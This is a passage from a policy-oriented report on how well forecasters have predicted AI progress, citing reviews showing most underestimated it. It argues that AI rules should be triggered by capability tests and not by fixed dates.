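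Both findings could be true, because the economists were thinking about the whole economy in 2050, while the workers were thinking about their own jobs in 2030. Anthropic's staff know their company's technology well but have a financial interest in its success, so their confidence is hard to interpret.

### How well forecasters have done

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

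The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early. Todd, more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32 percent on the difficult FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

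Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. Forecasts were about 13 points too low on a computer-use test and 20 points too low on a hacking test. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, including his own, so his list may not be typical. Still, nearly all the large errors in both reviews were in the same direction.

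Forecasters have done better on the economy. Most, including Todd, rightly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now. This was fairly easy to predict, because new technologies usually take years to spread, so their success provides little evidence about 2050.

The wording of expert surveys can mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts on its regular panel gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 percent probability. After criticism, it explained that the experts had been predicting what share of the panel would later describe progress as rapid. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, would have given the same answer.

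These errors matter for any rule with a fixed date. On 20 April 2026, when the best AI could reliably complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking how long those tasks would be by the end of the year. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. According to Todd, AI had already passed three hours in April.

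If a government had relied on those forecasts and given companies until January 2027 to prepare safeguards for models that can do three-hour tasks, the rule would have started at least eight months late. A rule that took effect when a model passed a test at that level would have applied at once, whatever experts had predicted. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit has the same advantage.

Such a rule needs a test that can still measure progress. FrontierMath no longer does this well, since a model that scores 94 percent has little room to improve. Forecasts can help regulators decide when to have harder tests and trained inspectors ready. Because past forecasts tended to be too late, regulators should prepare for the earlier dates in the range rather than the median.
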